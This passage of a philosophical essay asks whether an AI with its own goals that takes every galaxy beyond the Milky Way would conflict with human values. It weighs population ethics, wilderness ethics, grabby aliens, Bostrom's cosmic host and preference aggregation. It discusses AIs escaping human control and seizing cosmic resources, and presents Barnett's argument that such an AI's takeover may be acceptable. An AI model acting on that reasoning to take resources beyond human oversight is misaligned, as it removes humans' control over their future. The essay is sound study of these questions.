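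She could revise the view so that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many of them there are. That would make the ruined Earth a loss, but not the empty galaxies. But she probably also thinks it is bad to create someone whose life is nothing but misery. If miserable extra lives count against an outcome and happy ones don't count in its favour, a future with a billion wonderful lives and one miserable life is worse than extinction. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, includes extinction among the cases against such views, and concludes that person-affecting views "face extreme difficulties". On this asymmetric version, an AI that kept the galaxies lifeless would be doing some good, because a few of the people who might have lived there would have been miserable.

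Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers what the galaxies could do for people who are already alive. If none of the roughly six billion people then alive would ever use distant resources, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life on average, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if medicine stopped ageing, some of them might live long enough to benefit from those resources. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%, and if the benefit is billions of years of life with a greatly expanded mind, even a 1% chance could be worth a lot.

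Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what existing people should want from advanced AI. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it right away has a probability x of killing everyone. It then raises their life expectancy if

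$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40 ,$$

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence could extend people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

In this simple model, an AI that cured ageing, left everyone unharmed and took every other galaxy would be a complete success, because the model counts only how long people live. Someone who spent those 1,400 years on Earth would die long before anything could come back from Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. On the total view, the verdict on such an AI is the opposite, and the case for waiting is also different. At 170,000 deaths a day, the figure Bostrom uses, a ten-year delay means about 620 million deaths. On the total view, the same delay puts one galaxy in 500 million out of reach, so waiting is worthwhile if it makes a good outcome even slightly more likely.

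But existing people might have a use for galaxies if they could live long enough. Bostrom mentions that people who ran as software, with backup copies, could live vastly longer than 1,400 years. In one version of his model, each extra year adds less value than the one before, based on a figure typical of health economics. Without any discount for time, the value of a life is then proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a life twice as long is 1.67 times as good. The value never levels off. If a person could turn all her energy into years, 20 billion times as much energy would make her life about 40 million times as good. But economists fitted this kind of formula to ordinary human lives, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of a trillion years.

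Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view only to see what it implies, and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He appears to have written in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue the view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, more complicated view.

### Enough value in one galaxy

A second way to resist Bostrom's argument is to claim there is a ceiling on how good the world can be, like the ceiling on one person's satisfaction described earlier. If a flourishing Milky Way reaches 99% of that ceiling, the other 20 billion galaxies can add at most the remaining 1%.

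Putting a ceiling on value leads to strange choices about risk. Suppose the ceiling is 1, extinction scores 0 and a flourishing Milky Way scores 0.99. People should then choose a certain flourishing Milky Way over a 98% chance of 20 billion flourishing galaxies and a 2% chance of extinction, because the gamble is worth at most 0.98. Many people would agree with that. But if suffering also has a limit, at −1, the same reasoning favours a terrible gamble. Suppose a galaxy full of suffering scores −0.99. Rather than accept it, people should take a 2% chance of ending all the suffering and a 98% chance of spreading it to 20 billion galaxies, because that gamble scores about −0.98.

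Beckstead counts both kinds of extreme attitude to risk as drawbacks of such views. He also objects that they make the value of humanity's future depend on unrelated events. In one of his examples, world leaders plan a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that long ago an enormous number of people lived wonderful lives in a part of the universe nobody can reach. If value has a ceiling, that discovery could make it much less important to save humanity, which seems absurd.

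Views that set no upper limit on value also have a problem with risk, because they can favor extreme gambles. Forethought describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives in the solar system, without war or unnecessary suffering. On a linear view, this is vastly worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Beckstead shows that the simplest assumptions behind his own case for the far future imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He thinks that denying this conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious, and he offers no solution.

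Forethought also argue that most views with a ceiling are still demanding. The first thing to ask is what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, there may be so many other civilisations that humanity's contribution is tiny. Let V be a smooth curve that flattens towards a ceiling, B the amount of good that exists anyway, and n the amount that humanity adds. When n is small compared with B,

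$$V(B+n)-V(B)\approx n\,V'(B) ,$$

so humanity's contribution is almost exactly proportional to n. Twenty billion galaxies then add 20 billion times as much as one, even though the universe as a whole has a ceiling.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the value humanity adds. This would help the indifference view only if the ceiling were also low enough for one galaxy to get close to it. Forethought notes that views of this kind violate a basic principle of choice, because they can favour one option even when another is more likely to reach any given level of overall goodness.

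These views also need a way to combine good things with bad ones. If they limit each separately before adding them up, a tiny proportion of suffering can greatly reduce the value of an enormous future. Forethought suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good. By symmetry, one star system full of misery gets at least halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would contain that much misery if just one part in 10²² went wrong, and it would then have less than half the value it could have had.

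Forethought call this view "fussy". With the same proportion of misery, the Milky Way's hundred billion stars would contain only a hundred-billionth of a star system's worth, so the smaller future would be better than the larger one. The view gives no reason to object to an AI that takes galaxies and leaves them lifeless, but on this view an AI that filled them with suffering minds would be a disaster, particularly if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

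Only one kind of view that Forethought considers is really easy to satisfy. It subtracts the bad from the good, then sets a low limit on how much value humanity can add. Forethought finds one implication of this view implausible. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one small utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves most of what is possible. A defender of the indifference view may reply that every theory here has some implausible result, and that she would rather accept this one than give up a certain utopia for a one-in-100,000 chance of something larger.

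### When value isn't a sum

The remaining reply is that the value of a world is not the sum of the value of the lives in it. On the *average view*, an outcome is better when average wellbeing is higher. If people in every galaxy would have been equally happy, the average is the same with one galaxy as with 20 billion, so losing the rest makes no difference. On *variable-value views*, which fall between summing and averaging, extra lives add a lot of value when the population is small and very little when it is large.

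Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the disagreement with ten billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. Someone can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, it is always worse, because the average would stay below 1.5 instead of rising to 2.

But the ten billion may not be the only beings in the universe. Tarsney and Thomas add a *background population*, made up of everyone whom the choice doesn't affect, such as past humans and animals and distant aliens. Let Z be the size of this population and c its average wellbeing. Adding n people with wellbeing w changes the average by

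$$\frac{cZ+wn}{Z+n}-c=\frac{n\,(w-c)}{Z+n} .$$

If Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − c)/Z, and adding twice as many people does almost exactly twice as much good. The average view then behaves like a sum in which each life counts for its wellbeing minus c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views converge on such a sum as the background population grows.

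In their example, even a modest background population can reverse the conclusion. Suppose another ten billion beings exist with an average wellbeing of 0.5. Raising the original ten billion people to 2 now gives an average of 1.25, while creating a trillion people at 1.5 gives about 1.49. Someone who holds the average view should therefore create the trillion people.

The result covers 20 billion galaxies only if the background population is larger than the combined population those galaxies could hold. If it is only as large as the population of one galaxy, settling the Milky Way moves the average halfway from c to w, and settling all the other galaxies can add no more than the other half. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present human population. They also think it is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than any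 population that could ever exist within humanity's reach. Only the second claim would extend the result to galaxies, and it is harder to establish because it depends on beings nobody has observed.

The direction of the effect depends on c, the average welfare of the background population. If most background creatures are animals with short, hard lives, c is low, and losing billions of galaxies that could have held happy people is a great loss. If the universe is full of aliens who are happier than humans would ever be, extra humans lower the average, and losing the galaxies is an improvement. It seems odd that the value of a human future in Andromeda should depend on how happy the dinosaurs were. Parfit made a similar objection to the average view, arguing that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether someone should have a child today. Tarsney and Thomas reject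 the suggestion that people should just ignore the background when making decisions. But someone who shares Parfit's reaction may see their result as a reason to give up the average view, and would then no longer have this reply to Bostrom.

### Losing every galaxy but the Milky Way

The table gives the share of the future's value that remains if an AI takes every galaxy except the Milky Way and creates no conscious minds in the galaxies it takes. It assumes that people would otherwise have settled all 20 billion galaxies equally densely and happily.

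| View | Share of value left |
|---|---|
| Total view | one 20-billionth |
| Person-affecting view | all, unless people alive now could have used the rest |
| Low ceiling on what humanity adds (one galaxy reaches 99%) | about 99% |
| Ceiling on the value of a universe that is mostly full of others | about one 20-billionth |
| Average view, nobody else in the universe | all |
| Average view, background as large as one galaxy's population | about half |
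| Average view, background far larger than all the galaxies' populations | about one 20-billionth |

Someone who can't decide between these views could weight each by how likely she thinks it is. Forethought gives an example with three equally weighted views. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, common-sense utopia in the solar system scores 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling on value and 0.8 on each of two views with a ceiling. The average is about 0.53, so losing everything outside the solar system would remove nearly half of the future's value.

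This method assumes that all three views put the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future, and Forethought think that is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Because the method fixes the best future at 1, every smaller gain would have shrunk to less than a billionth of its former score on the unlimited view. A person using the method would then have had to give that view less than a billionth of its former influence over ordinary decisions, just because astronomers had discovered more galaxies.

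Forethought prefers methods that assign higher stakes to the unlimited view. Someone who uses one of them might conclude that distant galaxies matter more than almost anything on Earth, even if she thinks the total view is probably false. She would then be acting on a theory she thinks is unlikely because so much would be at stake if it were true, much as a 0.001% chance of a near-best future can outweigh a guaranteed utopia on the linear view.

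## Whether nature, alien life or the AI itself has a claim on distant resources

Bostrom's case against wasting the stars counts the people who could have lived there, so it applies to an AI only if people might have settled the galaxies it takes. WORSE USE, the premise that the AI's use is worse than some available alternative, can also rest on other comparisons. Someone who never wanted anyone to settle a galaxy may still wish the AI had left it alone, and another civilisation might have reached it if the AI hadn't. The AI's own use could be good or terrible, depending on whether it creates happy minds, suffering minds or none there.

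### Leaving lifeless worlds alone

The philosopher Holmes Rolston was an early defender of lifeless worlds. Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, grants that space looks hostile and mostly empty next to Earth. This could mean that Earth is a valuable accident among worthless worlds, or that the universe is fine-tuned to produce life and mind here. Rolston develops a third account, "projective nature", in which nature is an inventive system that keeps producing diversity, order and value on its own. If so, he argues, people ought to preserve six kinds of place in the solar system: places that deserve a proper name, exotic extremes, places of historical interest, places with creative potential, beautiful places, and places that could transform people's outlook.

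Most of these criteria apply only to exceptional places, so an AI could satisfy them by sparing a few thousand of the most remarkable galaxies and using the other 20 billion. Creative potential is different, because any galaxy that is still forming stars has some. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes a broader argument that natural processes have value even where nothing is alive, because they are the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life on Earth. An AI that pulled the hydrogen out of every star would end those processes, which would otherwise continue for trillions of years.

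The usual objection to giving nature a claim on distant resources is that matter has no value without minds. Rolston quotes the philosopher Bryan Norton, who wrote in 1991 that valuing always takes place from the viewpoint of a conscious valuer, and that only humans are valuing agents. If so, an AI would destroy nothing of value by destroying a galaxy that nobody cares about.

Norton's point is about who does the valuing, though, and a person can value something that has no mind. Rolston gives the example of a giant sequoia, which people can value for itself, without wanting it for timber or shade. Philosophers disagree about whether that value was already in the tree or came from the people, but an AI can conflict with human values either way. If someone on Earth wants Andromeda left as it is, an AI that dismantles it leaves her with less of what she values. Norton's view allows her claim,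 although it rules out one that belongs to the galaxy itself.

In *Valuing Humans and Valuing Places* (2018), the philosopher Tony Milligan sets aside metaphysical claims about inherent value and argues that people's practices of valuing make it plausible to speak of the "integrity" of a place. This approach suits a question about human values better than Rolston's does, but it probably protects less. People have long valued the Moon but have no practice of valuing an unnamed galaxy, so Milligan's approach gives weaker grounds for rejecting the indifference view the further out the AI goes.

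Some people object on behalf of the whole universe. In one online discussion about who should get the stars, a commenter was willing to let the other side have one star, but called using a whole galaxy "really gauche" and using the whole universe "repulsive". The commenter would trade more stars only for a credible promise to leave the rest alone, which is the promise an unbounded optimiser has most reason to refuse. This objection doesn't depend on humans having plans for the galaxies. It applies equally to people who want to settle them, and the commenter was responding to a proposal to fill the universe with humans.

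### An eighth of the solar system

Several writers have proposed rules for keeping the solar system wild. According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), they all cite precedents on Earth, such as the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty, and treat planets and moons as the main things people have duties to protect. Ideally, nothing from Earth, including astronauts and robots, would affect these places. By that standard, an AI built on Earth has no more right to Mars than a mining company does. The writers also urge people to act early, while the solar system is still almost untouched.

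*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) makes the most precise proposal, though for a different purpose. It argues that humanity should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while its economy is growing exponentially. It excludes the Sun from that total, and perhaps Jupiter, where gravity may make extraction impractical.

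Their argument is about how little warning exponential growth gives. They assume that the use of new materials in space grows by 3.5% a year, roughly the rate for iron since the start of the Industrial Revolution. It then doubles every

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.035}\approx 20\text{ years}.$$

An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves, but a space economy that doubled its use every 20 years would reach that limit in about 400 years. Three more doublings, taking just 60 years, would use up the rest. Mining the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, would add about 60 more years, and the far more distant Oort cloud of comets another 80. Elvis and Milligan doubt that a society could reorganise its whole economy in so short a time, and they think a limit will be much easier to agree on before anyone has money at stake.

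An AI could use up the remaining seven-eighths much faster. If its industry doubled every month, it would go from using an eighth of the solar system to using all of it in three months.

The arithmetic changes beyond the solar system because nothing can travel faster than light. If the AI's frontier moves outwards at a steady speed, the volume behind it grows with the cube of the time since it set out. Expanding from an eighth of the volume to all of it therefore takes as long as reaching the first eighth, which is billions of years for the most distant galaxies. An AI that kept to a one-eighth rule could still take everything within half the full radius, about 2.5 billion galaxies.

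Elvis and Milligan don't propose such a rule, and their reasons don't support one. They mainly want to prevent a crisis for future people who run out of materials. Their concern extends at least to people living in the next 500 years, none of whom could use anything from another galaxy. Their argument is a strong objection to an AI that strips the asteroid belt while people still want it, but that objection depends on human use. A society that had stopped growing could set their principle aside, so the principle doesn't protect lifeless rock for its own sake.

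### Remaking the cosmos

Baum and Owe ask what people should wish for if they found a genie that could rearrange all the matter within reach but couldn't do any moral reasoning. They answer that people should ask it to preserve Earth and its surroundings and turn the rest of the cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They consider the case for this strong but not definitive.

They are sceptical about preserving the whole cosmos. They write that it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good, whereas turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't follow from it. Someone can think it wrong both to turn a forest into a desert and to irrigate the Sahara.

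Even if Baum and Owe are right, their argument doesn't help an AI with an arbitrary goal, because they want the galaxies to become something better. They consider an AI that is told to maximise happiness and covers the cosmos in smiley faces, and they think the result might have no moral value. Suppose a wild galaxy is worth 1, a flourishing one 1,000 and a galaxy of smiley faces 0. A person with these values would gladly let a good civilisation use the galaxy, but would rather leave it wild than let the AI have it. She accepts WORSE USE whether the galaxy would otherwise have flourished or stayed wild. Her loss is 1,000 in the first case and 1 in the second, so her case for WEIGHT is a thousand times stronger in the first.

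### Aliens who would get there anyway

So far the options have been that the AI uses distant galaxies, people use them, or nobody does. But if other civilisations are expanding too, they would eventually occupy many of the galaxies that the AI and people left empty.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a fixed speed, visibly change the space they control, prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there, and stop only when they meet another grabby civilisation. An unbounded optimiser launched from Earth would probably count as one.

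The model starts from a puzzle about timing. Suppose that life has to get through n very unlikely steps before it can build a civilisation. The chance that it finishes by time t is then proportional to

$$t^{\,n}.$$

With six hard steps, which Hanson and colleagues take as a middle estimate, doubling the time available makes advanced life 64 times as likely to appear. Some stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Over 99% of advanced life should come after humanity, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no habitable planets that last more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space for anyone like us to appear in.

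They estimate how often these civilisations arise by treating humanity's date as a typical starting date. For the speed of expansion, they use the fact that astronomers see no alien territory in the sky. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from a civilisation D light years away takes D years to arrive. If the civilisation itself travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, it arrives after D/v years, so people could watch it coming for

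$$D\left(\frac{1}{v}-1\right)\text{ years}.$$

If aliens set out toward us from a billion light years away, we could see them a billion years before they arrived if they travelled at half the speed of light, but only about 110 million years before if they travelled at nine tenths. If aliens were slow, we would probably see some. If they are fast, they have already reached most of the places from which they could be seen, so nobody like us is there to see them. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, travel at more than about three quarters of the speed of light.

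"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that alien civilisations that expand and visibly change the space they control already hold 40–50% of the universe. It also estimates that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If an AI from Earth ended up with a similar number, it would get at most about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that physics would allow it to reach. Anyone who had counted on all 20 billion would then lose much less to the AI than they expected, though even 100,000 galaxies would still seem a large loss.

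These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Ord thinks it is more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that the model assumes expansion is visible, so the empty sky doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues admit that aliens might change their territory too subtly for astronomers to have noticed, in which case they could also be expanding more slowly.

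### How much would others use?

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, uses a different method and concludes that civilisations are more common. He applies the *self-indication assumption*, on which a person's existence is evidence for theories that imply more observers like her. He compares three theories, with one civilisation per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the first theory implies a trillion civilisations, and we would almost certainly have noticed one. The second implies about a hundred, which we could easily have missed. It also implies 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as the third does, so the assumption multiplies its odds relative to the third by 10¹⁰.

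With this assumption and a fuller model, Finnveden expects 95% of the reachable universe to belong to others already by the time anyone from Earth arrives. Of the remaining 5%, others would eventually reach about 70%, and about 30% would stay empty.

For every thousand galaxies within reach, then, the AI could take 50, and aliens would already have the other 950. Someone who hoped that people would settle the universe loses all 50. Someone who wants the universe left wild loses only 15, because aliens would have used the other 35 even if nothing had ever left Earth. The aliens lose those 35. If they would have used them well, someone who cares about happy lives wherever they occur can take comfort in the 950 galaxies the AI never gets, but has to count the 35 as a loss.

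*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates that if Earth produced no expanding civilisation, others would use 84% of the resources it would have used, or 64% on a conservative estimate based on Finnveden's work. The higher figure comes from Tristan Cook's simulations in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed view on which a person making a choice should also take into account that any exact copies of her elsewhere are choosing the same. A crowded universe contains more copies, so it matters more to her decision. On causal decision theory, she counts only what she brings about herself. She can bring about the most in a universe with no competitors, so that case matters more, and the claim that others would use most of the resources is mostly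 wrong. The 84% is therefore a weighting for people deciding what to do, not the probability that aliens will use a given galaxy.

It is even harder to say whether aliens would use the resources well. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments on both sides. Tomasik suspects that a random species would be less compassionate than humans, because humans happen to value compassion a lot. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humans also invented factory farming and are unusually aggressive for primates, and that we have a sample of one. Some aliens may also have lost control to their own AIs. If so, an optimiser from Earth may only be taking galaxies from other optimisers, which most people would find much easier to accept than taking them from a living civilisation.

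### Living victims and absent neighbours

The conflict is sharpest if the AI destroys an existing alien civilisation. Someone can be horrified by this without caring about empty galaxies or having a view about unused resources or future people. On a person-affecting view, the aliens alive when the AI arrives are victims, but those that would have evolved a billion years later are not.

Any alien civilisations that the AI would harm may be far away. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, even if civilisations typically last a million years, we can expect another to have ever been active in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 go on to become "grabby", meaning that they expand through space. Simple life could be much more common. In *The Ethics of Biocontamination*, Milligan describes a strong intuition that all life matters, even microbes, but finds this intuition hard to justify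 because people treat microbes on Earth mostly as things to use. Someone who disinfects her kitchen every day may still be appalled if an AI sterilises the only other living planet anyone has found. Her reaction is probably due in part to the planet's rarity, and if so, she would mind less if there were a billion like it.

An AI with slight concern for others could spare inhabited worlds while giving up little. Baum and Owe suggest preserving them as holes in the remade cosmos, like the holes in Swiss cheese. If one star in each galaxy had inhabitants, leaving it to them would reduce the AI's starlight by about one part in a hundred billion, although working around them might also cause delays, as with Earth. This would protect inhabitants who only want to keep their home, but it would do little for a young civilisation that had been about to settle its own galaxy.

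Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that a "cosmic host" probably exists, even if nobody ever meets it. The host is whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host is likely because there are so many ways for one to exist. For example, if the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains very advanced civilisations.

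The host may also have norms, and Bostrom argues that people and their AIs would have reason to respect them, partly out of prudence and partly out of ordinary decency. Decency here is like leaving a window open in a shared sleeping compartment because the other passengers asked for it, even if you are strong enough to close it. A good "cosmic citizen" might be free to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. But the newcomer would not get to decide how large its share is, or whether votes go by person, by civilisation or by energy.

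Bostrom expects the host to care less about what a new AI wants than about how well it cooperates, which depends partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied. He thinks human values are easier to satisfy than linear ones, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, while an agent with linear values would be indifferent. If AIs that escape human control tend to want everything, the host may prefer that people keep control. The exception would be if such AIs all end up with the same goal and already make up most of the host, in which case they would welcome another.

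Bostrom's argument gives people a reason to object to an AI that takes more than its share, and that reason doesn't depend on their having a use for galaxies. But the argument also weakens any human claim to those galaxies. A person who accepts it can complain that the AI took too much, but she has to admit that nobody on Earth knows what the shares are. The AI might also understand the norms better than she does and have prudent reasons to follow them.

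### When the AI enjoys its galaxies

If what matters is how much happiness the universe contains, it shouldn't matter whether the happy minds are human. From this total utilitarian view, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues, it may be about as good for the cosmos to go to an AI with its own goals as to one that shares ours.

Barnett thinks such AIs could well be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses and humans are both conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. The leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a machine could do too. If a conscious AI enjoys achieving its goals, it doesn't matter much that the goals look silly. Barnett sees no reason why a person's wish for a luxury watch should count for more than an AI's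 wish for a paperclip. On versions of utilitarianism that count satisfied preferences, the AI's preferences may matter even if it isn't conscious.

He also argues that few people are utilitarians. He expects people to spend their wealth mostly on themselves and their families, and many to keep wild places wild even where happy minds could live instead. So a utilitarian comparing the AI with humanity shouldn't assume that humanity would fill space with happy minds.

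Barnett thinks people who care about humans alive today have much clearer reasons to want an AI that shares their values. An AI that spares Earth removes that concern, so the rest of his argument is stronger here than in the case he mainly considers. If people would never have left the Milky Way, and nobody else wanted the other galaxies, a total utilitarian should welcome the AI as long as its minds have more happiness than suffering. If people would have settled every galaxy, the AI's minds have to be as happy and as numerous as those people would have been.

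Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of view in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement to their book. They agree that minds matter whatever they run on, and say they would love to see humanity share the universe with strange new kinds of people, but they don't expect a superintelligence to create them. It may not be conscious, and even if it is, it probably won't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares has estimated a 90% or so chance that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious, though he calls such figures off-the-cuff.

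Soares illustrates one feared outcome with a parable. An AI burns up humanity and several young alien civilisations, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows in which vaguely human shapes act out whatever its training taught it to want. The shows are complex, since no two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody watches them. The AI had itself taken apart long ago because keeping itself running was not the most efficient way to produce more shows.

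The disagreement between Barnett and Soares depends partly on what the AI needs minds for. An AI that wants to prove theorems would turn as much matter as it could into computers, and if sophisticated thinking produces consciousness, the galaxies it used could be full of conscious experience. An AI that wants to make cubes needs a little thinking to get started, but after that, nearly any matter it uses for minds is matter it can't make into cubes. Barnett's argument is much more plausible for the first AI than for the second, and neither he nor Soares can know which kind people would build.

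A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences must also decide whether a single AI that fulfils a single wish across 20 billion galaxies has satisfied one preference or an astronomical number of them. If it is one, the AI counts for no more than a person who gets the watch she wanted. If the AI's weight grows with the resources it uses, the agent that uses the most has the strongest claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone can care about all kinds of minds without accepting whatever any of them wants. An AI that doesn't value variety could use its head start to stop any other civilisation from existing in its part of the universe. People who want a universe full of different kinds of minds therefore have a reason to object to that AI, even if it enjoys its existence.

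Their objection holds against human settlement, good alien neighbours, and a wild universe in which new life might still evolve. Barnett's argument, by contrast, works only for people who judge the AI's galaxies by the total wellbeing in them. It doesn't address the concerns of people who wanted their own descendants to live there, or who wanted the galaxies left alone.

### If the AI's projects involve suffering

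*Longtermist implications* quotes a comment by MacAskill that a misaligned AI which promotes suffering, or something that involves a lot of it, is far worse than one that promotes something valueless. An AI could cause suffering without being cruel, for example by simulating human-like histories to predict how a rival will behave. Bostrom lists the ability to run vast numbers of such simulations among the likely powers of advanced civilisations. If the simulated people were conscious, wars and illnesses would be as bad for them as they are for us.

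Even a small share of the AI's computing could produce a great deal of suffering. On the figures Bostrom used in 2003, computers around one star could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. An AI that used a billionth of that capacity to simulate people who suffer would be running 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million for each person now alive.

A person can object to an AI filling a galaxy with miserable lives because she thinks an empty galaxy would be better. She need not regret the happy lives that never began or want the galaxy for anyone. Her objection holds even if people would never have reached the galaxy and no aliens wanted it, so most replies open to a defender of the indifference view don't answer it. It also fits the finding by Caviola and colleagues that people respond more strongly to the number of lives when those lives are bad.

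Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may prefer the AI to the alternatives. DiGiovanni notes that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less of what we value and also less of what we find terrible. Tomasik adds that minds modelled on humans might suffer in more of the ways we recognise. She could reasonably prefer an AI that makes only cubes if people or aliens would otherwise have taken factory farming to other galaxies.

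She would also be easy to satisfy in a bargain. She doesn't need any galaxies, only a promise that the AI's projects won't contain suffering minds, and an AI that gets nothing out of suffering might give up very little by agreeing. But as with any deal about distant galaxies, she would have no practical way to check that the AI had kept its promise.

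## Whose values count, and whether they are taken as they are or after reflection

People who want to settle the galaxies, people who want to leave them wild and people who only want them free of suffering may together be a small minority. If nobody else minds what an AI does there, it is unclear whether the AI conflicts with human values or only with some people's values. The answer could also change if "human values" means the values people would hold after more information and reflection.

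### Not minding and agreeing

Someone who doesn't care about a galaxy loses nothing when an AI takes it, but she hasn't agreed to it either. To consent, she would have to know what the AI proposed, understand roughly what was at stake and be free to refuse. If a neighbour took a box of old letters that she had forgotten was in her attic, she might never miss it, but he would have had no right to it. Unlike the letters, galaxies have no owner, so taking them without consent may not wrong anyone. Taking a galaxy also doesn't conflict with her values unless she minds not having been asked. But a company that built such an AI couldn't claim permission by citing polls in which most people don't care.

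People may also not care because they have never thought about it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and may not know what a solar system is. Yudkowsky says Fred still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

That is surely right, but Fred lives in the solar system, so the plan conflicts with his wish to stay alive even though he has no opinion about the plan itself. If the AI filled only a galaxy he can't see, that wish would give him no reason to object. He would object only if he had some other wish that applied there, such as a wish that nobody destroy beautiful things. The indifference view would be much stronger if people had considered distant galaxies and decided they didn't matter, but in the surveys of attitudes to space, many people had no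 settled opinion.

### When 1% of people care

Suppose 99% of the world's 8 billion people don't care at all about distant galaxies and the other 1%, or 80 million people, care greatly. An AI asks whether it may take all 20 billion galaxies within reach. It will leave Earth alone either way. In some versions, it also offers everyone a dollar for saying yes, while each person who cares would need $1,000 to make up for the loss.

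| How people decide | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, with the dollar on offer | The AI gets the galaxies, by 99% to 1% |
| Majority vote, no dollar, the indifferent vote at random | The AI doesn't get them, by about 50.5% to 49.5% |
| Majority vote, no dollar, the indifferent abstain | The AI doesn't get them, and nobody votes for it |
| Sum of gains and losses, with the dollar on offer | The AI doesn't get them, because $80 billion of losses outweigh $8 billion of gains |
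| Each resource goes to the people who want it | The 80 million get 250 galaxies each |

If the 7.92 billion indifferent people voted by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides would typically be about 90,000 votes, so the other 80 million would decide the result every time. The AI therefore wins a majority vote only if the indifferent have some small reason to say yes. A dollar would be enough, and a habit of agreeing to whatever is on the ballot might be too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought essay, warn that under majority rule, most people could ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly.

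Adding up preferences takes account of how much people care. If a share p of people lose b each and the rest gain a each, the AI should not get the galaxies when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a ,$$

which for 1% of people means that b must be more than 99 times a. The difficulty is measuring b. Someone who holds the total view could report a loss as large as 20 billion Earths, and her claim alone would outweigh everyone else's wish to stay alive.

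One remedy is to give each person 100 points to divide among everything they value. Suppose 99% of people put all their points on things near Earth, and the other 1%, about 80 million people, each put 50 points on the galaxies. An AI that took the galaxies would then destroy 0.5% of what humanity values, but half of what each person in that 1% values. Defenders of the indifference view can cite the first figure, and opponents the second.

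Dividing resources by who wants what avoids comparing one person's concern with another's. It also makes the majority's indifference count against the AI taking galaxies, since the minority can have all of them only because nobody else wants any. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar with digital minds. Even if most people care little about the welfare of these minds, the few who care could pay the rest to treat them better, as long as that is cheap.

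The division works less well if the 80 million disagree. If half of them want to build cities and half want wilderness, each half can have 10 billion galaxies, but someone who wants no cities in any galaxy still doesn't get what they want. If the AI counts as one more claimant, it gets 250 galaxies, but a division by bargaining power could give it nearly all of them.

### What people would want if they knew more

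In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred wants in this sense.

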